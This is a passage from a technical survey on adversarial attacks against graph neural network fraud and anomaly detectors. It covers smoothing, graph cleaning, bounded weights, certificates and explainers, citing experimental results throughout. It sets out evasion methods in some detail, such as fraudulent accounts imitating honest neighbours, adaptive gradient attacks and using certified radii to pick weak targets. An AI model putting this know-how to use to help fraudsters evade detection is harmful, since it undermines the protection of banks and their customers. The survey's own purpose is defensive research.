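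The theorem assumes independent errors with a mean of zero. The coordinated changes discussed earlier have neither property, so an attacker can keep the errors from cancelling. Smoothing with the normalised Laplacian does not shrink Mafi and colleagues' worst-case attack, because $\hat A$ leaves the attack's pattern of sizes across nodes unchanged.

The experiments do not test for this. All their feature noise is random and is also present during training, so the models could adapt to it. Liu, Ying and colleagues propose an "adversarial" version of smoothing, but its adversary alters the Laplacian, not the features.

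### An example with two accounts

Take a fraudulent account with a feature value of 1, connected to an honest account with a value of 0. With $\lambda=1$,

$$(I+L)^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

so the smoothed values are 2/3 and 1/3. The difference between the accounts has shrunk from 1 to 1/3. An adversarial change that alters this difference also shrinks to a third. If the developer retrains a linear classifier on smoothed data, its threshold stays at 0.5, halfway between the two accounts, and an attacker who moves the two values towards each other needs exactly as large a change as before.

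Other attackers do better or worse. The table gives the change per altered account that is needed to cross the threshold of 0.5.

| Connected accounts | What the attacker changes | Without smoothing | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent and honest | Both, towards each other | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fraudulent and honest | Only the fraudulent one, downwards | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Fraudulent and honest | Both, downwards | 0.50 | 0.17 |
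| Fraudulent and honest | Only the honest one, downwards | no effect | 0.50 |
| Two fraudulent | One of them, downwards | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Two honest | One of them, upwards (false alarm) | 0.50 | 0.75 |

In the second row, smoothing reduces the effect of the fraudster's change by a third but reduces the account's margin above the threshold by two thirds, so the fraudster needs a change only half as large. In the fourth row, smoothing makes an indirect attack possible. The attack requires the honest account's value to fall below zero, which can happen with standardised features.

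Smoothing helps in the last two rows, where the neighbour belongs to the same class. It would make it harder to frame an honest customer whose neighbours are also honest, and harder to hide a member of a fraud ring if the attacker can alter only that member. If the ring lowers all its members' values together, it still needs a change of 0.50.

The example assumes that the classifier receives one smoothed value at a time. Given both, it could recover the original values exactly, because the smoothing matrix is invertible.

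More neighbours make the conflict worse. If the fraudulent account has ten honest partners, each connected only to that account, its smoothed value is 1/6, and the partners together have five sixths of the influence on that value. In the sensor attacks described earlier, false readings at neighbouring sensors were already enough to mislead the detector, and smoothing would give such neighbours more weight.

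### Anomalies and high frequencies

Do real anomalies differ from their neighbours, as the fraudulent account does in the example? Tang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Graph Neural Networks for Anomaly Detection*, measured this with the ratio

$$S_{\text{high}}=\frac{x^\top Lx}{x^\top x}=\frac{\sum_k\mu_k\hat x_k^2}{\sum_k\hat x_k^2},$$

where $x$ holds one feature for all nodes and $\hat x_k$ is the strength of pattern $k$ in it. The ratio is the average frequency of the feature. In the two-account example, smoothing lowers it from 1 to 0.2.

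They proved that this ratio rises with the spread of a feature relative to its mean, if the values at all nodes are independent draws from one normal distribution. More anomalies, or more extreme ones, widen the spread and so push the feature's energy towards high frequencies, an effect they call a "right-shift". To test for this effect in real data, they removed the anomalies from four datasets and compared the result with removing the same number of random nodes. The datasets included T-Finance, a transaction network, and T-Social, a social network.

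| Dataset | Anomalous nodes (%) | Change in ratio without anomalies (%) | Same, most affected feature (%) | Change without random nodes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6.87 | −0.59 | −4.19 | +0.15 |
| YelpChi | 14.53 | −1.61 | −15.4 | −0.04 |
| T-Finance | 4.58 | −0.34 | −0.92 | +0.09 |
| T-Social | 3.01 | −5.36 | −13.2 | +0.08 |

The effect has the same direction on every dataset, but its average size is small on all of them except T-Social. On YelpChi, where one review in seven is anomalous, removing every anomalous review lowers the ratio by only 1.6 per cent. A few features carry most of the signal, and smoothing would damage those most.

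Tang and colleagues conclude that most GNNs are poorly suited to anomaly detection because they are low-pass filters, and that an anomalous node can look less suspicious by connecting to many benign ones. Their model uses band-pass filters, which keep a chosen range of higher frequencies. Keeping these frequencies should help the model find anomalies, but it also preserves any adversarial changes in them.

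*SmoothGNN* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses smoothing to help detect anomalies. It averages the features repeatedly and measures how far each node still is from its final state. On Amazon and T-Finance, this distance was larger for anomalous nodes than for normal ones after most rounds. A detector that scores nodes partly on this distance beat its best rival by an average of 14.66 per cent in AUC over nine datasets. The result suggests that light smoothing does not completely erase anomalies. It provides little evidence about evasion, because a fraudster who imitates the neighbours would also close the gap.

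Anomalies tend to be high-frequency, but there are many exceptions, and imitation can produce them. In *Modeling Spectral Energy Shifts in Spatio-Temporal Graph Anomaly Detection*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the features of some nodes with the average of their neighbours' features, and the energy moved towards low frequencies, the opposite of a right-shift. Some real anomalies may look like this as well. The paper reports that anomalies on YelpChi vary less from their neighbours than normal nodes do in many of the 32 features, though it gives the number as 26 in one place and half in another.

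These exceptions are bad for a defender. If the fraudster in the example lowers the feature from 1 to 0, both accounts have a value of 0 before and after smoothing, and no filter can recover the difference. An evader who hides among honest neighbours makes the node's features more like theirs, as the smoothing defence also does. Smoothing counters an attack only when the attack makes a node stand out, as attacks meant to cause false alarms do.

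Liu, Zhang and colleagues respond by giving their detector both kinds of evidence, so that it can learn to flag nodes that are suspiciously similar to their neighbours. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) looks for a mismatch between a new node's features and its neighbourhood, including cases where a fraudster can make the features look legitimate but not the context. Both methods depend on local differences that smoothing would reduce, so an operator could not simply smooth the graph before running them.

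### Cleaning the graph

Cleaning starts from the observation that structural attacks tend to connect dissimilar nodes. Four methods appear repeatedly in the literature, and Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, later attacked all of them:

- GCN-Jaccard compares the yes-or-no features of each connected pair before training. It divides the number of features both nodes have by the number that at least one has, and deletes the edge if the result is too low.
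- GCN-SVD replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps only the strongest patterns of connection. It does the same to the feature matrix.
- GNNGuard compares the nodes' current representations at every layer. It drops edges with a cosine similarity below 0.1 and gives the rest weights that depend on their similarity.
- Pro-GNN learns a new adjacency matrix together with the GNN's weights.

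Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, define Pro-GNN's new matrix $S$ as the one that minimises the GNN's loss plus

$$\lVert A-S\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert S\rVert_1+\beta\lVert S\rVert_*+\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top \hat L_S X).$$

The terms make $S$ sparse, low-rank and close to the given graph, and penalise edges between dissimilar nodes. The last term has the same form as the Laplacian smoothing penalty, but here $X$ is fixed and the edges change. The problem statement explicitly assumes that the attacker has not changed the features.

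A feature attack violates that assumption, and it adds no adversarial edges to remove. If a fraudulent account has altered its own features, deleting its edges leaves those features unchanged. Cleaning can also remove useful evidence. In the two-account example, the accounts are dissimilar because one is fraudulent, so a similarity filter would cut the edge before any attack. After the fraudster imitates the honest account, the filter would keep the edge because the accounts look similar.

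Similarity filters also let a feature attacker change the graph's structure. Suppose two connected nodes have three features each and share one, so their Jaccard similarity is 1/5. If the attacker removes the shared feature from one node, the similarity falls to zero and GCN-Jaccard deletes the edge, just as a structural attack could.

Cleaning could help against an indirect attack if the altered neighbour becomes very different from the target. But the attacks on sensors stayed within 0.1 of the true reading, which may be too small a change to trigger a filter. GNNGuard's first filter also uses cosine similarity, which ignores magnitude. A neighbour with features $(10, 20)$ has a similarity of 1 to a target with $(1, 2)$, so an attacker who multiplies all of a neighbour's features by ten would get past the filter.

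GCN-SVD is the only one of the four that modifies the features. A low-rank filter removes weak, scattered changes and keeps strong patterns. Mafi and colleagues' worst-case attack has rank one, so its entire magnitude is in a single pattern, and the filter would keep that pattern if the attack were strong enough.

Newer cleaning methods still work on edges. In *Enhancing Robustness of Graph Neural Networks through p-Laplacian*, Sirohi, Halder and colleagues (2024) replace the squared feature difference in the edge penalty with a different power. After a poisoning attack changed 25 per cent of the edges in Cora, their method kept 76.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.7 per cent for Pro-GNN. They tested it only against changes to edges. The method that Jia, Deng and colleagues (2025) present in *KCES* can also only change which edges the GNN uses. They score each edge, without any training,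 by how much its removal changes a measure linked to the GNN's test error.

### What adaptive attacks did to these defences

Most papers on cleaning tested their defence against an attack computed on an ordinary GCN. Such an attack wastes part of its budget on edges that the defence removes. Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 defences, chose seven popular ones and designed an edge-only attack for each, with full knowledge of the model and its defence.

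The attack on GCN-Jaccard searched only edges that survive the filter, and a first working version took about half an hour. The attack on GCN-SVD took three days, because the defense's low-rank step gives unstable gradients. The attack replaced that step with weights that measure how well each new edge fits the graph's dominant patterns, so it could select edges that the filter would keep. On Cora-ML, changing 2 per cent of the edges then reduced GCN-SVD's accuracy to below 24 per cent.

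The adaptive attacks lowered the robustness scores of all seven defences by 40 per cent on average. The scores summarise accuracy over a range of budgets, so the result does not depend on a single budget. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the rest were about equal to it.

Two methods kept some advantage in some settings. GRAND deletes the features of random nodes in each training copy of the graph, then averages over neighbourhoods. Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average over neighbours with something close to a median. A median should also resist a few neighbours with corrupted features, so the method might help against indirect feature attacks. In an anomaly detector, however, it may give less weight to the anomaly itself, because it gives less weight to whatever lies far from the median of a neighbourhood.

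Mujkanovic and colleagues discuss feature changes in an appendix, where they point out that six of the seven defences do not deliberately address them. The exception is GCN-SVD, but its developers had tested it only against Nettack, which mostly changes edges when it can change both edges and features. In preliminary experiments with feature perturbations, Mujkanovic and colleagues found no considerable gain from GCN-SVD over an undefended GCN, even though the attacks were not adaptive, so they saw little point in designing a stronger attack.

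The paper gives no figures for these experiments, and its main tests use citation networks with binary features. The negative result is still the most direct evidence available on how a cleaning method performs under feature attack. The paper also suggests label propagation, which spreads known labels along edges and ignores the features, as a useful baseline for future tests. If a defended GNN does worse than label propagation under a feature attack, it would be better to ignore the features.

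An adaptive attack on Laplacian smoothing would be much easier than the one on GCN-SVD. Smoothing is a fixed linear operation, so the gradient for the original features is

$$\nabla_X\ell=(I+\lambda L)^{-1}\nabla_F\ell .$$

The attacker runs PGD as usual and multiplies by one extra matrix at each step. This steers the attack towards changes that neighbouring nodes share, which smoothing hardly reduces.

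*Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) supports the same conclusion for a different kind of model, GNNs pretrained for use on many graphs. It tests four ways of correcting an attacked input. Standardising the input was the strongest fixed defence, but an attacker who knew about it restored the attack's full effect. Randomized smoothing, which the next section covers, lost most of its benefit against an attacker who averaged over the noise.

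Detecting the attack worked better than correcting it. A test for unusual representations, fitted only on clean data, kept an AUC of about 0.87 on one model under an adaptive attack. On a second model, the attacker could push the test's performance towards chance only by letting the attack's success fall from 0.37 to 0.12. The test was weaker on a third model, with an AUC of 0.66. The approach suits anomaly detection, although these models are not anomaly detectors, because an operator can treat signs of tampering as another reason to investigate.

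### The 2026 benchmark

The largest comparison so far looks more favourable to cleaning. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, trained models more than 453,000 times to test seven attacks on six datasets. They tuned every model before attacking it and added well-connected nodes to the usual targets. But all the attacks on defended models change edges, and most are not adaptive.

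The table shows the share of targets that each model misclassified, averaged over the attacks on citation networks. The models had classified every target correctly before the attacks. GARNET rebuilds the graph from its strongest patterns, and RUNG uses robust aggregation.

| Model | One edge changed (%) | Five edges changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Four undefended GNNs, average | 27.8 | 52.2 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 24.8 | 50.9 |
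| GRAND | 20.3 | 40.9 |
| GARNET | 18.9 | 45.2 |
| RUNG | 18.8 | 33.2 |
| GNNGuard | 5.5 | 17.6 |

GNNGuard did far better than the other defences, while GCN-Jaccard was barely better than no defence. But Mujkanovic and colleagues had attacked GNNGuard and other defences adaptively, and found that deleting edges worked especially well against GNNGuard. Ngo and colleagues did not test attacks tailored to each defence, reasoning that a real attacker may not know which defence is in use, so their figures describe an attacker without that knowledge.

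A defense can score perfectly on a structural test and still have no protection against feature evasion. On Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages whose links mostly join different classes, GNNGuard misclassified none of its targets under any attack because it had deleted every edge in the graph, so changes to the edges could no longer affect it. Without edges, a GNN classifies each node by its own features alone, so a direct feature attack would act on it without any dilution from neighboring nodes.

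Fraud graphs carry a milder form of this risk. GNNGuard would probably keep most edges, since they join honest accounts, but fraudulent accounts often deal mainly with honest ones, and it would cut the edges between them. RUNG did better on graphs like Chameleon in the benchmark, misclassifying about 2 per cent of targets or fewer when an attacker changed one edge after training. But it took about 71 minutes to train on PubMed, compared with four seconds for GNNGuard.

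Ngo and colleagues ran feature attacks only on undefended models. The attacks succeeded against 94.9 per cent of nodes with few connections and 11.9 per cent of nodes with many. This fits the earlier calculations about dilution and suggests that new accounts need protection most. The methods that ranked highest were the same as in the structural tests, so Ngo and colleagues treat structural attacks as representative of both kinds. But GNNGuard's result on Chameleon shows that the same defences may not work against both, even if the attacks rank similarly.

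### The missing test

A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no controlled test of smoothing on an anomaly detector under feature evasion, though an earlier one may exist. Such a test would train the same detector with several values of $\lambda$, including zero, and set each threshold to give the same false-alarm rate on clean data. It would then run PGD through the smoothing step, with separate runs for attackers who control the target, its neighbours or both.

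It would also have to count hidden anomalies and false alarms separately, because overall accuracy could rise even as more fraud went undetected. Going by the two-account example, smoothing should reduce false alarms about honest accounts with honest neighbours, but make it easier to hide a fraudulent account that deals mostly with honest ones.

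## Bounded weights and certified robustness

A developer can limit how much the weights magnify a feature change, instead of changing the input or training on attacks. Abbahaddou and colleagues did this in the Graph Convolutional Orthonormal Robust Network (GCORN), one of the few defences designed for feature attacks from the start. Such a limit can also bound how far any permitted change moves a node's score. If that bound is smaller than the score's distance from the threshold, no permitted change can alter the decision, and a proof of this is called a robustness certificate.

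### Expected robustness

Abbahaddou and colleagues define the vulnerability of a model $f$ as a probability:

$$\mathrm{Adv}_\epsilon[f]=\Pr\big(\lVert f(\tilde X,A)-f(X,A)\rVert>\sigma\big).$$

The graph comes from the data distribution, $\tilde X$ is a random point within $\epsilon$ of the original features, and $\sigma$ is the smallest change in output that counts as a successful attack. A model has expected robustness at level $\gamma$ if the probability of a successful attack is at most $\gamma$.

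Expected robustness does not imply robustness to the worst case, although they argue that it does because the worst attacks are among the permitted changes. If 1 per cent of the permitted changes alter a decision, a random change alters it with probability 0.01, but an attacker who can find one of those changes always succeeds. The gap is large when there are many features. Cora has 1,433, and a random change of length $\epsilon$ typically moves a node by only about $\epsilon/\sqrt{1433}$, or $0.026\epsilon$, in the most harmful direction. An attacker can move it by the full $\epsilon$, 38 times as far. Expected robustness therefore measures a detector's resistance to random faults better than its resistance to evasion.

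The upper limit they derive on this probability is more useful against attackers, because it starts from a limit on the effect of every permitted change. If each node's features change by at most $\epsilon$ in $L_2$ norm, one version of that limit for a GCN is

$$\lVert\Delta h_t\rVert_2\le\epsilon\;\prod_{l=1}^{L}\lVert W^{(l)}\rVert_2\;\sum_u(\hat A^L)_{tu},$$

where $\lVert W\rVert_2$ is the largest factor by which $W$ stretches any vector. This resembles the linear formula for a score change, but it also holds with ReLU, which never enlarges a difference. Abbahaddou and colleagues use other norms and then divide by $\sigma$ to get $\gamma$. The division discards information. If no permitted change can move the output by more than 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 1, the true probability is zero, but the formula gives 0.5.

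### Near-orthonormal weights

The developer cannot choose the graph, so GCORN controls the weights. A matrix with orthonormal columns (perpendicular columns of length one) stretches no vector. In every forward pass, GCORN divides each weight matrix by its largest stretch and then moves it towards the nearest orthonormal matrix, in its simplest version by repeating

$$\hat W_{k+1}=\hat W_k\Big(I+\tfrac12\big(I-\hat W_k^\top\hat W_k\big)\Big).$$

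Each step turns a stretch of $a$ into $a(3-a^2)/2$, so a stretch of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one step and 0.995 after two. The steps are differentiable, so gradients can pass through them during ordinary training.

GCORN largely avoids Mafi and colleagues' objection to shrinking the weights, because it evens out how much the weight matrix stretches different directions. Suppose a matrix stretches a useful direction by 1 and a direction open to attack by 3. Halving all the weights leaves the ratio at 3 to 1, but orthonormal weights make it 1 to 1. If the useful evidence lies in the direction stretched by 3, however, evening out the stretches weakens that evidence relative to everything else. That could hurt an anomaly detector that has to amplify a faint signal.

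The theory also fits the tested model only loosely. The norms in Abbahaddou and colleagues' theorem can be as high as 4 for a 16-by-16 orthonormal matrix, and 16 is the hidden size in most of their tests. Their networks also end in ordinary neural network layers, which the theorem does not cover. The evidence for GCORN's robustness is therefore mainly experimental.

### How GCORN performed

The tests used five networks of papers or researchers, with features rescaled to continuous values. The table gives accuracy (%) under PGD and under strong random noise. Parseval regularisation is an older method from computer vision that also pushes weights towards orthonormality.

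| Dataset | PGD: GCN | PGD: Parseval | PGD: GCORN | Noise: GCN | Noise: Parseval | Noise: GCORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 54.1 | 68.6 | 71.1 | 41.7 | 55.3 | 57.6 |
| Citeseer | 52.3 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 38.2 | 51.2 | 57.3 |
| PubMed | 66.1 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 60.1 | 61.3 | 65.8 |
| Coauthor-CS | 71.3 | 77.3 | 79.6 | 69.9 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 67.5 | 67.6 | 68.1 | 66.4 | 66.1 | 67.3 |

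GCORN did best in every row, but on Cora it gained 17 points under PGD, and the older method already gained 14.5. The PGD attack was fairly mild, since random noise hurt the GCN more on all five datasets. Under Nettack, which targeted 40 nodes per dataset, GCORN did best on three of the five.

The protection had only small drawbacks. On Cora, accuracy without an attack fell from 79.2 to 78.8 per cent, and training time rose from 2.8 to 4.8 seconds. On OGBN-Arxiv, the largest graph, training took less than 1 per cent longer, because the extra work depends on the size of the weight matrices, not the size of the graph.

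Abbahaddou and colleagues also attacked the edges and added noise to the features at the same time. GNNGuard, a graph-cleaning defence that filters edges by comparing features, then did worse than an undefended GCN on all four datasets, while GCORN did best. The exact figures are doubtful, though, because the GCN scored 76.7 per cent on Cora under the combined attack but only 41.7 per cent under nominally weaker noise alone.

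No one seems to have tested GCORN independently, on fraud data or elsewhere. Mafi and colleagues did not include it in their experiments. Abbahaddou presents it again in his 2025 thesis, alongside RobustCRF, which corrects the predictions of an already trained GNN. This correction assumes that similar inputs should get similar outputs, which could favour a disguised anomaly.

Bounding the weights also gives less protection to detectors that compare the input with a reconstruction. Even if the reconstruction stayed the same, changing a node's features by $\epsilon$ could change its reconstruction error by $\epsilon$.

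### From a bound to a certificate

An account whose score is 0.12 above the threshold is certain to stay flagged if no permitted change can lower the score by more than 0.10. If the limit is 0.30, the account could still be safe, because the limit may be far above what any real attack achieves. A certificate can prove that a node is not vulnerable because it does not depend on a search for attacks, which can only prove that a node is vulnerable.

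Multiplying the norms of the layers usually gives a very loose bound. Zügner and Günnemann obtained a tighter one for GCNs with binary features in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019). Their attacker can flip a limited number of features at each node and in total. Trying every combination would take too long, so they relax the problem to a linear program, which can be solved quickly. In the relaxed problem, features may take fractional values, and each ReLU may output anything in a triangle that contains its true curve. For example, if a ReLU's input lies between −1 and 3, the relaxed version may output as much as 0.75 at an input of 0, where the real one outputs 0.

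The program searches for the attack that leaves the smallest margin. If that margin is positive, no real attack can succeed, because the relaxed attacks include all the real ones. If it is negative, the attack may work only on the relaxed network, so the node's status stays unknown.

The constraint solver of Liu and colleagues, which produced the results on username length, gives a definite answer whenever it finishes. It first encodes only the last layer and lets that layer's inputs take any values within computed bounds. If none of these values can change the decision, the node is robust. Otherwise the solver adds the previous layer, which rules out some of the values, and repeats the check. It reports a node as vulnerable only if an attack still works with every layer included.

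The drawback is computation time. Liu and colleagues set a limit of 300 seconds per node on one processor core, for networks with three layers and 32 units in each hidden layer. At that limit, checking the roughly 188,000 accounts in the blockchain dataset described earlier could take up to 1.8 years of processor time.

If an attacker can change only one feature with ten possible values, running the detector on each value is enough to check robustness without a solver. With six such features, the same check takes a million runs.

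### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs only the detector's decisions, so it works with any architecture. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, describe the general method. For continuous features it goes as follows:

1. Make many copies of the feature matrix and add independent normal noise with standard deviation $s$ to every entry.
2. Run the detector on each copy and take the majority vote. Let $p$ be the winning decision's share of the votes.
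3. Work out how far an attacker could reduce that share. If the attacker changes the features by $\delta$, the noisy copies of the altered graph still overlap with those of the original, so the votes cannot change completely.

For the least robust detector that is consistent with the observed share, the new share is

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{s}\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The decision is safe as long as this stays above one half, which holds for every change smaller than the radius

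$$R=s\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $s=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, the radius is $0.25\times1.28=0.32$. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so an operator who wants it has to use the voting version instead of the original detector.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly, so the certificate uses a lower confidence limit. *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses* (Wang, Pang and Dong, 2023) gives the standard method, which is based on the beta distribution. If 900 of 1,000 copies agree, $p$ is at least about 0.87 with 99.9 per cent confidence, and the radius falls to 0.28. Even if all 1,000 agree, the radius is only 0.62, and raising it to 0.95 takes 100,000 copies that all agree.

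The radius applies to the total change over the whole graph. A radius of 0.32 covers a change of 0.32 at one node but only 0.032 at each of 100 nodes, so it gives little protection against a coordinated attack.

BETA, the indirect attack on sensors, could change five sensors by 0.1 each. Over GDN's window of five readings, the change has a Euclidean norm of $0.1\times\sqrt{25}=0.5$. Certifying robustness to a change of this size with a vote share of 0.9 would require noise with a standard deviation of 0.39. The readings lie between 0 and 1, so that much noise would hide most faults.

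### Variants for graphs

Gaussian noise does not suit binary features, and flipping every feature with the same probability is not much better, because most are zero. If a node has 20 ones among 1,433 features, flipping each feature with a probability of 0.1 removes about 2 ones and adds about 141 false ones. Sparsity-aware smoothing, which Bojchevski and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses separate probabilities for removing and adding ones. Removing ones with a probability of 0.6 and adding them with a probability of 0.01 would delete about 12 and add about 14. The certificate then has two radii, one for deletions and one for additions.

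Abbahaddou and colleagues applied this method to feature changes on Cora and found that GCORN had higher certified accuracy than a GCN at every radius they tried. Certified accuracy is the share of nodes that have a certificate and that the model classifies correctly. This result makes sense because a model that reacts less to small changes should give more consistent predictions under noise.

Scholten and colleagues propose hierarchical smoothing to defend against attackers who control only a few nodes. It selects each node with probability $q$ and adds noise only to the selected nodes, so the others keep their exact features. The guarantee weakens as the number of attacked nodes $r$ grows, because the noise can mask the attack only if it covers all of them, which happens with probability $q^r$. In the worst case, the attacker wins every vote in which at least one attacked node has no noise.

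Suppose $q=0.9$, $s=0.25$ and the winning share is 0.95. The radius is about 0.36 for one attacked node and 0.09 for five. For seven or more there is no certificate, since $0.9^7$ is below one half. Ordinary smoothing with the same vote share would give 0.41 for any number of nodes, so hierarchical smoothing can do better only if the untouched features make the votes more consistent or allow stronger noise. Scholten and colleagues report a better balance of accuracy and robustness on images and in node classification, but a large fraud ring would still be a difficult case.

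*AGNNCert* (2025) replaces noise with a fixed division of the graph into subgraphs, classifies the node in each and takes a vote. If 45 of 60 subgraphs give the same label and an attacker corrupts 14 of them, that label still wins by 31 to 29. The guarantee depends on how many subgraphs the attack reaches, regardless of how much it changes the features. The version that divides the graph by node tolerated up to 200 altered nodes and edges on node classification data.

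Voting across subgraphs is suited to defending against attackers who can completely change a few accounts. But if the target's own features enter every subgraph, a single change to them could alter every vote. Using more subgraphs lets the detector tolerate more corrupted votes but lowers its accuracy, because each subgraph contains less evidence. For example, splitting a port scan of 1,000 flows across 60 subgraphs leaves about 17 flows in each.

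### AuditVotes certifies edges, not features

*AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the accuracy loss caused by smoothing. It repairs each noisy graph before classifying it and discards votes in which the model has low confidence. The attacker in its threat model can add and delete edges but cannot change features, so the certificates do not cover feature evasion. The repair step might help a feature attacker, because it uses the features to decide which edges to restore or remove.

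Their results still show how badly noise can damage a classifier. On Citeseer, ordinary smoothing against 20 added edges had an accuracy of 14.7 per cent without an attack, about what guessing among the six classes would achieve. Its certified accuracy was also 14.7 per cent, as one would expect from a model that puts every node in the same class. AuditVotes raised the certified accuracy to 72.6 per cent.

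This failure would be obvious on Citeseer but easy to miss on fraud data, where a model that labels every account honest could have a certified accuracy of 99 per cent.

### Certifying an anomaly detector

Noise is most likely to make a detector miss anomalies that occupy a small region of feature space. Suppose a detector flags accounts whose typical payment is between 0.9 and 1.1, just below a reporting limit. An account at 1.0 is clearly suspicious. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 leaves only 31 per cent of the account's copies in that range, so the majority vote is benign. Because the benign share is 69 per cent, the method also certifies this wrong decision, with a radius of 0.12.

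Lowering the voting threshold to 10 per cent of the copies would catch the account, and the same formula would then guarantee the alarm against any change smaller than $0.25\times(1.28-0.49)=0.20$. It would also cause more false alarms, because honest accounts near the suspicious range would pass the lower threshold too. In a forecasting detector, noise can cause false alarms rather than missed anomalies, because it raises the forecasting errors and may trigger an alarm at every time step until the operator resets the threshold.

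Evaluating a certified detector requires measuring the share of all real anomalies that it flags and is guaranteed to keep flagging, which certified accuracy does not measure. Certificates for honest accounts also matter, but only because they protect against false alarms.

A certificate may also fail to cover a real transaction. The extra payment of 0.5 ether in the earlier example changes the account's mean, count and total by −0.3, 1 and 0.5. This change has an $L_2$ length of 1.16, which a radius of 0.32 does not cover. If the features have standard deviations of 5, 10 and 50 and the developer standardises them, the length drops to 0.12, which the radius does cover. But a payment to a new partner also adds an edge, and a certificate for feature changes alone then does not apply, however large its radius. *AGNNCert* suits this case better because it covers both feature and edge changes.

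Liu and colleagues' exact results on Amazon and Yelp appear to be the only certified results for feature changes on fraud graphs, and no comparable results seem to exist for network intrusions. Their separate limits for each feature also model a fraudster better than a radius that is equal in all directions. Smoothing scales better, because each noisy copy of the graph provides a vote for every node. But 10,000 copies still require 10,000 runs of the detector, which the operator has to repeat when the graph changes. At 99.9 per cent confidence per account, up to about 188 of 188,000 certificates could be wrong.

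Certificates can also help attackers. Wang and colleagues computed each node's certified radius, the number of edge changes it could provably withstand, then directed existing attacks at the nodes with the smallest radii. This made the attacks substantially more effective. They note that the approach extends easily to feature attacks. A bank that certifies its accounts therefore has reason to keep the radii secret, and could use them to decide which accounts need a closer look.

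## Explanations as a guide to hardening and to attack

Certified radii show which accounts are easiest to attack, but not which of their features to change. An explainer can help with that by ranking the features, nodes or edges that most influenced a decision. The ranking can help a defender choose what to protect and an attacker choose what to change. Most tests of the defensive uses involve detectors that are not GNNs, and none shows an advantage over plain adversarial training for the same amount of computation.

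### How explainers produce a ranking

The simplest explainers use gradients. *ReconXF* (2025), a study of how attackers can exploit published explanations, defines this kind of explanation as the gradient of a node's prediction with respect to the features. In the linear GNN described earlier, the gradient for feature $j$ of node $u$ is $(\hat A^L)_{tu}\,w_j$, so the explainer ranks nodes by their influence on the target and features by their weights. An FGSM attack on a single target uses the same gradient, up to a constant factor.

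A gradient describes only the effect of a small change. Integrated gradients add up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline $\bar x$, such as an average account, to the actual input $x$. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) gives the formula, which for feature $j$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x)=(x_j-\bar x_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(\bar x+a(x-\bar x))}{\partial x_j}\,da .$$

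Shapley values, which come from game theory, measure how much a feature adds to the output on average when the features enter in random order. Trying every order would take too long, so *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) estimates the value for a GNN fraud detector from $M$ random samples:

$$\hat\phi_j=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(f(x^m_{+j})-f(x^m_{-j})\big).$$

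Each sample consists of two inputs that mix the account's features with those of a randomly drawn account. The two inputs differ only in whether feature $j$ comes from the original account. SHAP, a popular family of Shapley-value methods, includes faster approximations for neural networks.

Mask-based explainers learn which parts of the input the model needs. GNNExplainer, in the form that *Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations* (2021) uses, looks for masks $M_A$ and $M_F$ that minimise

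$$-\ln f\big(A\odot s(M_A),\,X\odot s(M_F)\big)_{v,\hat y},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $s$ squeezes every value to between 0 and 1, and $\hat y$ is the model's decision about node $v$. The edges and features with the highest mask values form the explanation. A mask does not show whether a feature raised or lowered the fraud score, which is why the fraud study added Shapley values.

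These methods can disagree even on a simple model. The made-up detector from the introduction computes $z=1.5x_1-1.0x_2+2.0x_3-2.5$ for an account with features $(1.0,\ 0.4,\ 0.8)$. The gradient ranks the third feature highest. With a baseline of $(0.2,\ 0.4,\ 0.7)$, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give 1.2, 0 and 0.2, so they rank the first feature highest. The second feature gets zero because its value equals its baseline value, yet raising it by slightly more than 0.2 would hide the account. A defender who protected only the features with high Shapley values would leave the second feature unprotected.

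### Choosing what to perturb in training

A ranking can be used to concentrate adversarial training on the most influential features or nodes. The closest test on a GNN used a road traffic model, which forecasts readings from connected sensors much as GDN does but does not flag anomalies. *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training* (Liu, Zhang and Liu, 2023) perturbed the readings of some sensors during training and then attacked the trained model's inputs.

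When Liu, Zhang and Liu always chose which sensors to perturb by a fixed ranking, either number of connections or PageRank (a measure of centrality), the model forecast worse under attack than when they drew new sensors at random at every step. Perturbing 80 per cent of the sensors made training unstable and the model overfitted, while perturbing 10 per cent gave a steadier result. They therefore trained a second network to choose a new set each time, with the goal of finding the sensors that raise the loss most.

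This is evidence against fixed rankings, but neither ranking uses the model's weights, so an explainer might do better. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (2022) uses gradients to find the most influential sensors at each moment, and reports that training on the resulting attacks made forecasts significantly more robust. Adversarial training could account for the whole gain, whichever sensors were attacked, so testing the ranking's contribution would require a comparison with training on attacks against the same number of randomly chosen sensors.

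### Counterfactual augmentation

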